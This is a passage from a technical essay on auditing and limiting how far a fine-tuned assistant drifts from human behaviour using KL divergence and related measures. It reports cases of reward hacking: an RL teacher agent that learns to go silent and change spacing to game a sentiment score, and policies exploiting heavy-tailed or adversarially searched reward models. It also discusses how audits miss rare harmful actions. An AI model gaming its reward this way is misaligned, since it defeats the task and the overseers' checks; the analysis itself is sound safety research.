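That advantage can disappear when the policies are far apart. With best-of-ten, the assistant apologizes about once in a thousand cases and the true KL is 0.69 nats. $k_3$ is about 505 on an apology and 0.19 on any other opening. About nine in ten samples of 100 openings contain no apology, and for those samples the $k_3$ estimate is 0.19 nats, while the plain log ratio gives 0.69. If the assistant never apologizes, as when it samples from the top half, the correction no longer averages zero and $k_3$ stays at 0.19 however many samples the company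 takes. So $k_3$ is risky for an audit, because it can understate the divergence of a policy that has dropped much of what people do. The same problem appears if someone applies $k_3$ to the probability ratio of a whole case instead of to each token and then adding the results.

The full-vocabulary calculation doesn't have this weakness. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives it from Rao–Blackwellization, a standard statistical technique that replaces a random quantity with its conditional average. The estimate remains unbiased and its variance can only fall or stay the same, but it requires more computing. Mixtral, the model Cohen and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 1,000-token case involves 64 million probabilities across the two models.

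Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, reduce the computation by calculating the exact terms for the $k$ most likely tokens and sampling one token from the rest, weighted to keep the estimate unbiased. For large $k$, they suggest considering a version that leaves out the rest, which is biased but less noisy. That version makes sense for training but is a poor choice for an audit, because the tokens that begin an unusual act may well be outside the top $k$.

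Even with exact sums over next tokens, the contexts are still sampled. Li and colleagues construct two policies that differ by 1 nat in a single context and agree everywhere else. As that context becomes rarer, the trajectory KL goes to zero while the largest per-token KL stays at 1. For the company, the rare context might be a customer who asks for the money to go to a relative's account. If one case in 10,000 includes that request, a sample of 400 will most likely contain none, and no estimator can measure the divergence in that context without an example of it.

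### Whose contexts to measure in

The contexts in the chain rule come from the improved policy. The company already has plenty of human transcripts, so it may prefer to run both models over those and compute the per-token KLs there instead of generating new cases. This gives a different quantity, which describes what the assistant would do next if clerks had handled each case up to that point.

Suppose clerks skip the identity check in one case in 1,000, the imitation model matches them, and the improved assistant skips it in 20% of cases. This choice contributes 0.88 nats. Suppose also that after skipping the check, the assistant diverges from the imitation model by another 3 nats over the rest of the case. Averaged over the assistant's own cases, this later divergence contributes 20% of 3, or 0.6 nats, for a total of 1.48. Averaged over the clerks' transcripts, it contributes only 0.003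 nats, because clerks so rarely skip the check. Measuring on the transcripts therefore shows that the assistant is more willing to skip the check, but almost entirely misses what it does afterward.

This figure also differs from KL(human, improved). Both use human contexts, but KL(human, improved) averages over the tokens people chose and puts the human probability on top of the ratio. Li and colleagues use this consistent version to compare their two policies, taking both the contexts and the tokens from the older one. Mixing one policy's contexts with the other's tokens doesn't give the KL divergence between the two distributions of cases in either direction.

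The substitution is reasonable if the change is small enough. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) alter a model's behavior by adding a vector to its internal state just before it chooses each token. They penalize the vectors according to how much they change the output probabilities. To save computation, they estimate how sensitive the probabilities are to the vectors only once, in contexts that the original model produced. They prove that the resulting gradient matches the gradient of the full trajectory KL to first order when the vectors are small and the length is fixed. Part of their bound on the error grows with the summed size of the changes at all earlier tokens, so the bound is looser for long texts. They state that the approximation has no guarantee for large changes, and a rise from one case in 1,000 to one in five is a large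 change.

### A correct value with the wrong gradient

So far the task has been to measure a finished policy. Many developers also use a KL estimate during training, as a penalty, and here a correct estimate can have an incorrect effect. Training needs the gradient of the KL, which describes how the divergence changes as the model's weights change. The weights affect the KL in two ways: they change the log ratio of each sampled token, and they change which tokens the policy samples. For an unbiased estimator $\hat{k}$, the gradient therefore has two parts:

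$$\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, m) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \hat{k}(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat{k}(y)\, \nabla \ln \pi(y)\big].$$

If a programmer puts the estimate into the loss and lets the software differentiate it, the software treats the samples as fixed and computes only the first part. Tang and Munos worked out the effect on each estimator. For the plain log ratio, the first part averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. For $k_3$, the first part is the gradient of KL(reference, improved), which has the two policies in the reverse of the intended order. For half the squared log ratio, the first part is the correct gradient, even though the estimate itself is biased.

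The reversed penalty does little to restrain strange new actions. Tang and Munos found the $k_3$ version in published descriptions of GRPO, a popular training method, and in open-source code. They also give the resulting policy, which makes each action's probability proportional to $m(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where $r$ is the score and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the opening-line example with $\beta = 1$, the assistant asks in 73% of cases under the intended exponential reweighting and 71% under the reversed penalty. With the looser penalty $\beta = 0.25$, the figures are 98% and 89%.

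Their experiments with language models also show little difference when the policy stays close to the reference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, and the intended and reversed penalties gave similar reward for a given amount of KL. In another experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, starting from a large divergence. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, while the $k_3$ version made little progress.

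A penalty that sums per-token terms also gives only part of the gradient of the trajectory KL, even with the right estimator. An early token influences which contexts come later, and those contexts have their own divergences, but the per-token terms don't account for this influence. In the same imitation experiment, including the missing part of the gradient reduced the KL faster.

Zhang and Ba argue that developers of reasoning models should use per-token penalties rather than the full gradient, which penalizes each token for all the divergence that follows it until the end of the text. They found that the full gradient didn't help in long chains of reasoning with reliable rewards. Their own method raised a small model's score on a set of olympiad problems from 50.8% to 53.9%. It measures the KL from a moving average of the policy's recent weights, which suits their goal of stable training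 but doesn't set a fixed limit on how far the policy can move from human behavior.

A KL penalty listed in a training log is weak evidence that the policy stayed close to its reference. The company should use fresh cases to measure how far the finished assistant has moved from the imitation model.

### Where the divergence sits

Most per-token divergences for a fine-tuned model can be close to zero. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba studied models after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. They mainly compared a 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two versions of it fine-tuned by different methods, DAPO and SimpleRL. The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 32 answers per problem. The researchers compared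 the next-token distributions of the base and fine-tuned models at every position in answers that the fine-tuned models had written, so the contexts came from the improved policy.

Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of token positions for the model trained with DAPO, which used no KL penalty, and at over 98% for SimpleRL. On average, it was highest at the start of an answer, fell through the middle and rose a little toward the end, although individual answers had spikes throughout. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions, so further training doesn't always produce such sparse changes.

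To find out whether the few large changes mattered, the team swapped tokens between the models. They let the base model write each answer but drew the token from the fine-tuned model wherever the two distributions differed by more than a threshold. With SimpleRL as the fine-tuned model, changing about 38 tokens per answer, or 3.9% of the total, raised the base model's accuracy on the 2024 problems from 8% to over 25%, which matches SimpleRL's accuracy. With DAPO, changing about 280 tokens, or 7.8%, raised it from 8% to over 44%. In the reverse swap, putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of SimpleRL's answers lowered SimpleRL's accuracy from 25.5% to about 8%.

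Most of the replacement tokens looked reasonable to a human reader. Where the divergence was large, the fine-tuned model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time, so the training mostly reordered tokens that the base model already ranked highly. It would have been hard to tell from the average per-token divergence that changing one token in 25 could triple a model's accuracy.

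These results are about mathematics, and they measure distance from a base model, not from people. They also use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and can't exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. It is convenient for finding the positions that changed, but its per-token values don't add up to the trajectory KL. It is also insensitive to rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in 1,000, the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats, and the main analysis dropped the least likely tokens before comparing. A token that starts something harmful could therefore become a thousand times more likely at a position that counts as unchanged.

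### The silent teacher

A 2024 experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows how a policy can concentrate its divergence in a few tokens and change a whole conversation. They used Mixtral, then a nearly state-of-the-art open model, with no fine-tuning to follow instructions. One copy wrote the student's side of a conversation with a teacher. The trained agent wrote the teacher's side, and another copy of Mixtral served as its reference. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

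They first tried the standard fixed penalty per token. When the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. So they built the limit into the policy. At each token, the agent chose what fraction of its remaining KL budget to use, and the software mixed its preferred distribution with Mixtral's until the divergence matched that amount. They raised the budget slowly during training to a final value of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it learned to get much less reward than the others.

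With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher's line was empty, the student's reply tended to be empty too, and the classifier gave empty replies a neutral 0.5. This reward was dependable, and shorter turns allowed more rewards per episode. The agent also changed the transcript from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it couldn't change the spacing or make every reply empty without exceeding its budget, but it used nearly all of that budget to move toward this behavior and partly succeeded.

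The agent used most of its KL budget in the first few turns. By the chain rule, the total divergence is the sum of the expected divergence at each turn, and later silent turns add little because Mixtral continues patterns and assigns a high probability to more silence. Suppose, with invented figures, that Mixtral gives an empty first line a probability of one in 1,000, an empty second line one in ten, and each later empty line nine in ten. An agent that is always silent then adds 6.9 nats on its first turn, 2.3 on its second and 0.1 on each turn after that. Ten silent turns total about 10 nats and twenty total about 11, of which the first two turns contribute 9.2.

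The choice of contexts also changes the answer here, but in the opposite direction from the skipped identity check. In ordinary transcripts the teacher has been talking, so every turn would look like the first one, and ten turns of the same policy would come to 69 nats.

Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare pairs of transcripts. It judged the unmodified Mixtral teacher better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7%, and it judged the 10-nat agent better than the 20-nat agent in 82.3%. It also rated the Mixtral teacher more complex and unpredictable than the 20-nat agent in 96% of comparisons. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but it is obvious from the transcripts that the trained teacher had stopped talking.

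The researchers then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the KL available per token. The share of empty lines stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, though it should have fallen for both if KL per token determined how strange the behavior looked. A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens and one of 20 nats over 512 both allow 0.039 nats per token, but only the second was enough for an agent to go silent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that people who fine-tune language models should think in terms of total KL instead of KL per token.

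They also doubt that the totals show how far the agents are from real teachers. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and they find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just said "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agents were probably more than 10 nats from real teachers while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral. Nobody measured the distance from real teachers, so this is an informed guess, though it is consistent with their theorems about imitation models.

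In the experiment, the per-token average was a bad guide to behavior when conversation length changed. But the experiment used one environment, one reference model and a very simple trained component, so it doesn't establish how often larger systems find such shortcuts.

Per-token averages work better when the task and the typical length stay the same. Bao and colleagues trained students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to follow teachers that had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, and tracked how far each student moved from its starting point using the average $k_3$ per token. Early in training, accuracy rose almost linearly with the square root of this average in all 25 combinations of student and teacher. The 7-billion-parameter students reached peak accuracy at roughly 0.08 to 0.10 nats per token. For a 1,000-token answer that would be 80 to 100 nats, far beyond the budgets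 in the silent-teacher experiment. A developer can use such a curve to judge when to stop training on a particular task, but it doesn't measure rare behavior.

For the refund assistant, the company should compare the total with a KL limit and use the per-token values to see where the total comes from. If most of the 10 nats comes from the greeting, the assistant's tone has probably changed. If most comes from the point where the assistant decides whether to open the payment screen, someone should read those cases. The largest per-token values can also reveal a software fault, such as the routing error that added 6.8 nats to a single token.

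## How common a rare event can become within a KL budget

A KL limit applies to the whole distribution of cases, but the company's lawyers worry about one particular event, a refund paid into a stranger's account. Clerks make that mistake in one case in a million. The definition of KL divergence determines how often the assistant could make it within a given limit. Even under a limit that looks strict, the mistake can become more than a thousand times as common.

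### From nats to a probability

Divide all possible cases into those that include a misdirected payment and those that don't. Let $p$ be the reference's probability of a misdirected payment and $q$ the improved policy's. The chain rule works for this division as it does for tokens, so the trajectory KL has one part for which group a case falls into and another for the differences within each group:

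$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{trajectory}} = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} + q\,D_{\text{event}} + (1-q)\,D_{\text{rest}}.$$

Here $D_{\text{event}}$ is the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over cases with a misdirected payment, and $D_{\text{rest}}$ is the same for all other cases. Neither can be negative, so

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{trajectory}} \ge q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

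This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, the result that discarding detail can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. Here we discard everything about a case except whether money went to a stranger.

Setting the right-hand side equal to the budget and solving for $q$ gives the highest probability that the budget permits.

| Budget per case (nats) | Highest probability if people do it once in a million cases | Events in a million cases | Highest probability if people do it once in a billion cases |
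|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1,600 | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 12,000 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 95,000 | 5.9% |
| 10 | 76% | 760,000 | 52% |
| 13.8 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 70% |

A budget of 0.01 nats for a 1,000-token case averages 0.00001 nats per token, yet it allows the assistant to misdirect 1,600 payments a year where clerks would misdirect one. With a budget of 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million, the assistant could misdirect every payment. Cohen and colleagues allowed some of their agents 20 nats per conversation, which by itself does not limit how often a one-in-a-million event can occur.

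The last column shows that an event a thousand times rarer among people has a limit only about half as high at the smaller budgets, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the event's rarity.

The company's KL budget would have to be about 0.000014 nats per case to guarantee, without other safeguards, no more than ten misdirected payments a year. Changing the opening line by best-of-two sampling uses 0.131 nats, more than 9,000 times as much, so a budget that strict would rule out almost any improvement.

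KL divergence is much better at limiting changes in averages than changes in how often rare events happen. For any score between 0 and 1, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average to the square root of half the KL, which is 0.07 at 0.01 nats. The company can therefore be confident that a policy at that distance has roughly the same average rating as the clerks, while still knowing very little about how often it makes the rarest mistakes.

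If the company measures against an imitation model that overestimates how often clerks misdirect payments, the permitted probability is higher still.

### What would push an event toward its limit

The figures in the table are upper limits. A policy reaches them only if $D_{\text{event}}$ and $D_{\text{rest}}$ are both zero, meaning that it makes every case with a misdirected payment more likely by the same factor and keeps the relative probabilities of all other cases the same. Exponential reweighting does this if the score has one value for cases with the event and a lower value for all the others, because changing the relative probabilities within either group would not raise the average score.

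A satisfaction score depends on many things, so most of the budget would go to tone, speed and generosity. The score is also the same whoever receives the money, so misdirected payments can become more common only through their connection with something that raises the score, and skipping the identity check is a likely example. In the earlier example, clerks skipped the check in one case in 1,000 and the assistant skipped it in 20% of cases, which contributed 0.88 nats. Suppose one skipped check in 1,000 leads to a misdirected payment, and that these payments have no other cause. The assistant then misdirects 200 payments in a million cases. That is far below the limit of about 85,000 at 0.88 nats, but the company still has 200 angry customers a year instead of one.

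How common a rare event can become also depends on the optimization method. Best-of-n sampling can make an event at most $n$ times as common, since at least one of the $n$ draws has to contain it. With 8,192 draws, a one-in-a-million event happens less than 0.82% of the time. The KL divergence of that policy can be as high as 8 nats, and a developer who knew only that figure could conclude only that the event happens less than 63% of the time.

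A reward closely tied to the event is more worrying. The double payments from the earlier example come close to this. A fraudster who talks the assistant into sending him someone else's refund is satisfied with the result, so if the company trains on his rating, it directly rewards the misdirected payment.

### Unheard-of behavior in one case in 10,000

So far the assistant has made a familiar human mistake more common. It could also do something that people essentially never do, as long as it does so rarely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a policy that copies the reference except in a small fraction $a$ of cases, when it produces one particular text. If the reference gives that text a much smaller probability $r$, the KL divergence is approximately

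$$a \ln \frac{a}{r}.$$

If the imitation model gives each token in a fixed 100-token string a probability of 1 in 22,000, the whole string has a probability of about $e^{-1000}$, so no clerk would ever type it. An assistant that types it in one case in 10,000 has a trajectory KL of $0.0001 \times (1000 - 9.2)$, or about 0.1 nats per case, which is less than the KL from the new opening line. With a budget of 10 nats, the assistant could type it in 1% of cases.

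A test on 1,000 cases can easily miss this, and it can't give a KL estimate near the true value of 0.1 nats. The sample has about a 90% chance of containing no such string, in which case the sampled log ratios average almost exactly zero. If the string turns up once, that case alone adds about 991 nats to the total and raises the estimate to 0.99 nats.

Summing over the full vocabulary can reveal some of the divergence even when the sample contains no strange case, because the sum includes tokens that the assistant could have written but didn't. But in this example, the string's first token has a probability of 0.45 in 10,000 under the imitation model and 1.45 in 10,000 under the assistant, a difference that contributes only 0.00007 nats. Nearly all of the remaining divergence comes from the string's later tokens, in contexts that the sample never reaches, so the average is still close to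 zero.

The individual probabilities are more useful than their average. The company can list the tokens whose probability has risen by the largest factor, make the assistant write each one, and let it continue from there. If it goes on to type the string, each further token adds about 10 nats, which is easy to notice. But a threefold rise in an unlikely token may be far down a long list, and if the unusual behavior begins with an ordinary word, there may be no visible rise. If a rare phrase from the customer triggers the behavior, test cases without that phrase won't show where the behavior branches off.

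### Rewards with heavy tails

An optimizer gains little by producing such a string unless the reward for it is enormous. If scores run from 0 to 1, a behavior that occurs in one case in 10,000 can raise the average score by at most 0.0001. Kwa and colleagues studied rewards with no upper limit. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an outcome and $X$ is the scoring error. They ask whether limiting the KL divergence protects $V$ when a developer optimizes $U$.

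They find that the answer depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of a reward above $t$ shrinks as $t$ grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

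Their Theorem 1 states that from any heavy-tailed reference distribution one can construct another with an average as high as one likes and a KL divergence as small as one likes. The construction raises the probability of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$ and scales down everything else. Since these rewards are all above $t$, they add at least about $c$ to the average. The policy changes all probabilities within each group by the same factor, so its KL divergence is given exactly by the two-group formula, which is at most about

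$$\frac{c}{t} \ln \frac{1}{\Pr(\text{reward} > t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost goes to zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose the reward under the reference policy exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for $t$ above 1. A policy that gets rewards above one million with a probability of one in 10,000 has an average reward about 150 higher, and its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.003 nats. Getting rewards above one billion with a probability of one in ten million raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of less than 0.00001 nats. If the probability of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$ instead, raising the average by 100 in this way takes about 100 nats, whatever the threshold. Theorem 2 states that for any light-tailed distribution, a finite KL divergence keeps the average finite, and the average returns to the reference's as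 the divergence goes to zero.

Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, where a policy writes text token by token and the reward depends only on the finished text. It assumes that nothing random happens between tokens, so it doesn't directly cover a refund chat where the customer's replies vary.

If the scoring error makes the proxy heavy-tailed while true value is light-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, but no more true value than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" means that the optimization achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster. But Theorem 1 applies to any quantity, including losses. If the losses from the clerks' mistakes are heavy-tailed, a policy very close to the clerks could have an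 arbitrarily high average loss.

These theorems prove that bad policies exist within the KL limit, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget. Once a policy gets most of its score from rare, extreme errors, making those errors more extreme raises the score more than improving its ordinary answers does, and training may lower the quality of those answers to free some of the budget.

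### Light tails help only if errors are independent

Theorem 4, the positive result for light tails, requires the error $X$ to be independent of the true value $V$. Exponential reweighting multiplies a text's probability by $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$, which is $e^{V/\beta}$ times $e^{X/\beta}$. If $X$ and $V$ are independent, the factor $e^{X/\beta}$ doesn't affect the distribution of $V$, so loosening the penalty keeps increasing true value, without limit if $V$ has no upper bound.

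Errors in real scores are probably not independent of quality, and some weaker conditions that sound sufficient are not. In a counterexample from the same paper, the true value $V$ follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 when $V$ is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. But as one selects texts with higher and higher scores, their average true value falls back toward zero, because the highest scores belong to mediocre texts with large errors.

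The counterexample selects every text above a threshold, much as a quantilizer does. For this kind of selection, Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for extreme scores ends up selecting for error alone. They also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. With normal errors, true value kept rising with the number of draws. With lognormal or Student's t errors, it rose and then fell, and in five of six combinations the fall began after about 100 to 1,000 draws. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, it never rose noticeably above zero.

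### Tests of reward models since 2024

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts from Llama 2 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but it was unclear whether they were heavy-tailed in the technical sense.

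Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the paper also includes a search that changes a text token by token to raise its reward. The best text it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama 2, and its average reward would rise by about 0.019 (the paper prints 0.026, which doesn't match its own figures). Selecting high-scoring texts would raise the average reward far more for the same divergence.

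This text was a poor choice because its reward was small, not because of the KL limit. Producing it in one case in 10,000 would use only 0.13 nats. If a more thorough search had found a text with a reward of a billion, the policy could have exploited it within the same budget. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

Those models are now old, but later tests of ordinary outputs have mostly given similar results. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave to partial solutions to competition mathematics problems. The distributions had irregular shapes overall, but a normal curve closely fitted the top 20% of scores in every example shown.

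A normal tail doesn't guarantee that selecting for high scores is safe. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 responses to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems, using six recent reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. A few draws then favor correct answers, while a great many draws favor wrong ones, since the highest scores come from the wider distribution. For normal scores with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$, where $c$ is for correct and $w$ for wrong, they estimate that wrong answers catch up at about

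$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

draws. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, this is about 3,000 draws, or at most 7 nats by the best-of-n formula. In this situation a KL budget is useful, because it can stop the optimization before wrong answers take over. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, however, the crossover comes after only seven draws, and the developer can't tell from the budget alone which situation applies.

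Deliberate attacks can produce much more extreme scores than ordinary text does. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a small model to find token sequences that the same Skywork reward model would overrate. Under a KL penalty, the reward distribution developed a heavier upper tail than a normal curve. As the policy moved away from its reference, the score from the targeted reward model kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. A reward model whose scores look light-tailed on normal text can therefore have exploitable extremes elsewhere. We can't infer from this attack how often ordinary training would find such sequences, because it passed raw token numbers to the reward model and left out the user's prompt.

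Measurements of tails are also imprecise. Statisticians often summarize a tail by a shape parameter, which is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a power law. An estimate from the top 1% of 16,000 scores has a standard error of about 0.08 when the true value is zero, according to the standard formula cited in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026). A power law in which the chance of exceeding $t$ falls as $1/t^{10}$ has a shape parameter of 0.1, so the estimate would barely distinguish it from an exponential tail. The lognormal distribution also has a shape parameter of zero, even though it is heavy-tailed and Theorem 1 applies to it. So a developer can't rule out catastrophic Goodhart by fitting a curve to ordinary scores.

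Limiting the range of the reward is more dependable. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post that presents the same theorems, recommends either a bounded reward or a cap on how much more likely any action can become. Kwa and colleagues warn that a bound can misrepresent what people want. A trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, may be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. The company's ratings already have a top score, so catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense can't happen there. The 9.5% in the table still applies, because it doesn't depend on how large the reward is.

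### Would training expose the problem?

The forum post originally claimed that, from a policy's actions alone, it could be impossible to tell whether the policy was exploiting extreme rewards or matching its reference. A commenter objected that a policy has to encounter extreme rewards during training to learn to seek them, and that rewards large enough to change the policy despite being rare should be easy to spot as outliers. The commenter allowed for one exception, a model that works out the reward function and goes straight to high-scoring behavior without having tried it. The reply accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult," but maintained that future training methods might prepare a policy for situations it had never met, or work in ways that developers couldn't inspect.

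The objection is convincing for behavior like the 100-token string. In a million training cases, nobody would see a text with a probability of $e^{-1000}$ by chance. Ordinary training could reach it only through a series of more likely texts with rising rewards, and those would appear in the logs. Zhang and colleagues give an example that suggests how slowly extreme rewards can accumulate under a milder heavy tail. A selector picks the highest of $n$ values with probability $1/\ln n$ and otherwise picks at random. If the chance that a value exceeds $t$ is $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$, the gain is about 8 with 1,000 draws and 15 with a million, while the KL divergence stays below 1 nat. The gain has no upper limit, but a gain of 100 would take an impossible number of draws.

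Kwa and colleagues' own training experiment also supports the objection. They trained Pythia 1B with a reward that included a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the," while the software adjusted the KL penalty toward a target of 0.5. Partway through, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it wrote little besides "the," and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. The experiment confirms that a KL penalty can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed, but anyone who read the output or looked at the reward would have noticed. It isn't an example of a policy that behaves normally in almost every case and fails in a few.

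Looking for outliers works only when the harmful behavior has an unusual reward. A double payment earns the top rating, but so do thousands of ordinary refunds, and a skipped identity check only makes the customer slightly happier. Both can become much more common without producing extreme values in the training logs. If the company trains the assistant with test accounts, a skipped check may not send money to a real stranger until after release. The company would have to check the payments to find the ones that went to the wrong person.

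## Divergences that cap the largest increase in probability

KL divergence allows such large increases in rare events because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. Making an event a thousand times as common adds only 6.9 to that logarithm, which is then weighted by the event's still small probability. A measure that gives large ratios more weight can set a much lower limit on the increase.

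The main alternatives are total variation distance, chi-squared divergence, Rényi divergence and the likelihood-ratio cap. We can compare them using a quantilizer that samples from the top-scoring 1% of the clerks' cases. It makes each of those cases 100 times as likely and never produces the others. Its KL divergence from the clerks is $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. If the company knew only that number, it would have to allow for misdirected payments in 38% of cases.

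### Four measures applied to one policy

In the formulas below, $h$ is the reference, $\pi$ is the improved policy and $y$ is a complete case. An event has probability $p$ under $h$ and $p'$ under $\pi$.

For total variation, the formula and the bound are

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi, h) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |\pi(y) - h(y)|, \qquad p' \le p + \mathrm{TV}.$$

Total variation is the largest gap between the two policies' probabilities for any event. The average of a score between 0 and 1 can therefore change by no more than the total variation. But the limit on how much probability an event can gain is the same however rare the event was. The top-1% quantilizer has a total variation of 0.99 from the clerks, which permits almost anything. Even a total variation of 0.01 would permit 10,000 misdirected payments in a million cases.

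The chi-squared divergence is the average squared relative change in probability, taken over the reference distribution:

$$\chi^2(\pi, h) = \sum_y h(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{h(y)} - 1\right)^2, \qquad p' \le p + \sqrt{\chi^2\, p\,(1-p)}.$$

For the quantilizer, the relative change is 99 in 1% of the clerks' cases and −1 in the rest, so the average squared change is $0.01 \times 99^2 + 0.99 = 99$. As with KL, the bound follows from sorting cases by whether the event occurs. For an event with a probability of one in a million, the bound is about 1%.

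Squaring the ratios makes chi-squared much stricter than KL about behavior that people essentially never show. A KL limit of 10 nats let the assistant type the 100-token string in 1% of cases, but a chi-squared limit of 99 keeps the string's probability below $10^{-216}$. Chi-squared is weaker for events that are rare but not unheard of, which can still become much more likely because the bound contains a square root. Guaranteeing at most ten misdirected payments in a million cases would require a limit of about 0.00008, while changing the opening line by best-of-two sampling already produces a chi-squared of 0.25.

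Rényi divergence has an adjustable order $\alpha$, which can be any number above 1 here:

$$D_\alpha(\pi, h) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\ln \sum_y h(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{h(y)}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad p' \le \left(p\, e^{D_\alpha}\right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

The Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1, equals $\ln(1 + \chi^2)$ at $\alpha = 2$, and becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. For the quantilizer it is 4.6 nats at every order, because the ratio is 100 for every action the quantilizer takes. The bound still tightens as the order rises, from 4.6% at order 1.5 to 1% at order 2 and 0.025% at order 10. The developer has to choose the order, and at high orders the divergence depends almost entirely on the few largest ratios, which are hard to estimate.

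A likelihood-ratio cap limits the ratio itself:

$$\pi(y) \le C\,h(y) \text{ for every case } y, \qquad p' \le C p.$$

The bound comes from adding up the cases that contain the event. For the top-1% quantilizer, $C$ is 100, so the assistant misdirects at most 100 payments in a million cases.

| What the company knows about the top-1% quantilizer | Value | Highest probability if people do it once in a million cases | Highest probability if people do it once in a billion cases |
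|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.99 | 99% | 99% |
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 38% | 25% |
| Chi-squared | 99 | 1% | 0.03% |
| Rényi divergence of order 10 | 4.6 nats | 0.025% | 0.00005% |
| Ratio cap | 100 | 0.01% | 0.00001% |

Every row describes the same policy. If misdirected payments are no more common among the top-scoring 1% of cases than elsewhere, the policy's true rate of such payments is still one in a million.

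The ratio cap also leaves much more room for ordinary improvement than a KL budget with the same guarantee. With a cap of 10, the assistant can sample from the best tenth of the clerks' cases, which puts it 2.3 nats from the clerks, and it still misdirects at most ten payments in a million cases. A KL budget would have to be about 0.000014 nats to guarantee the same limit.

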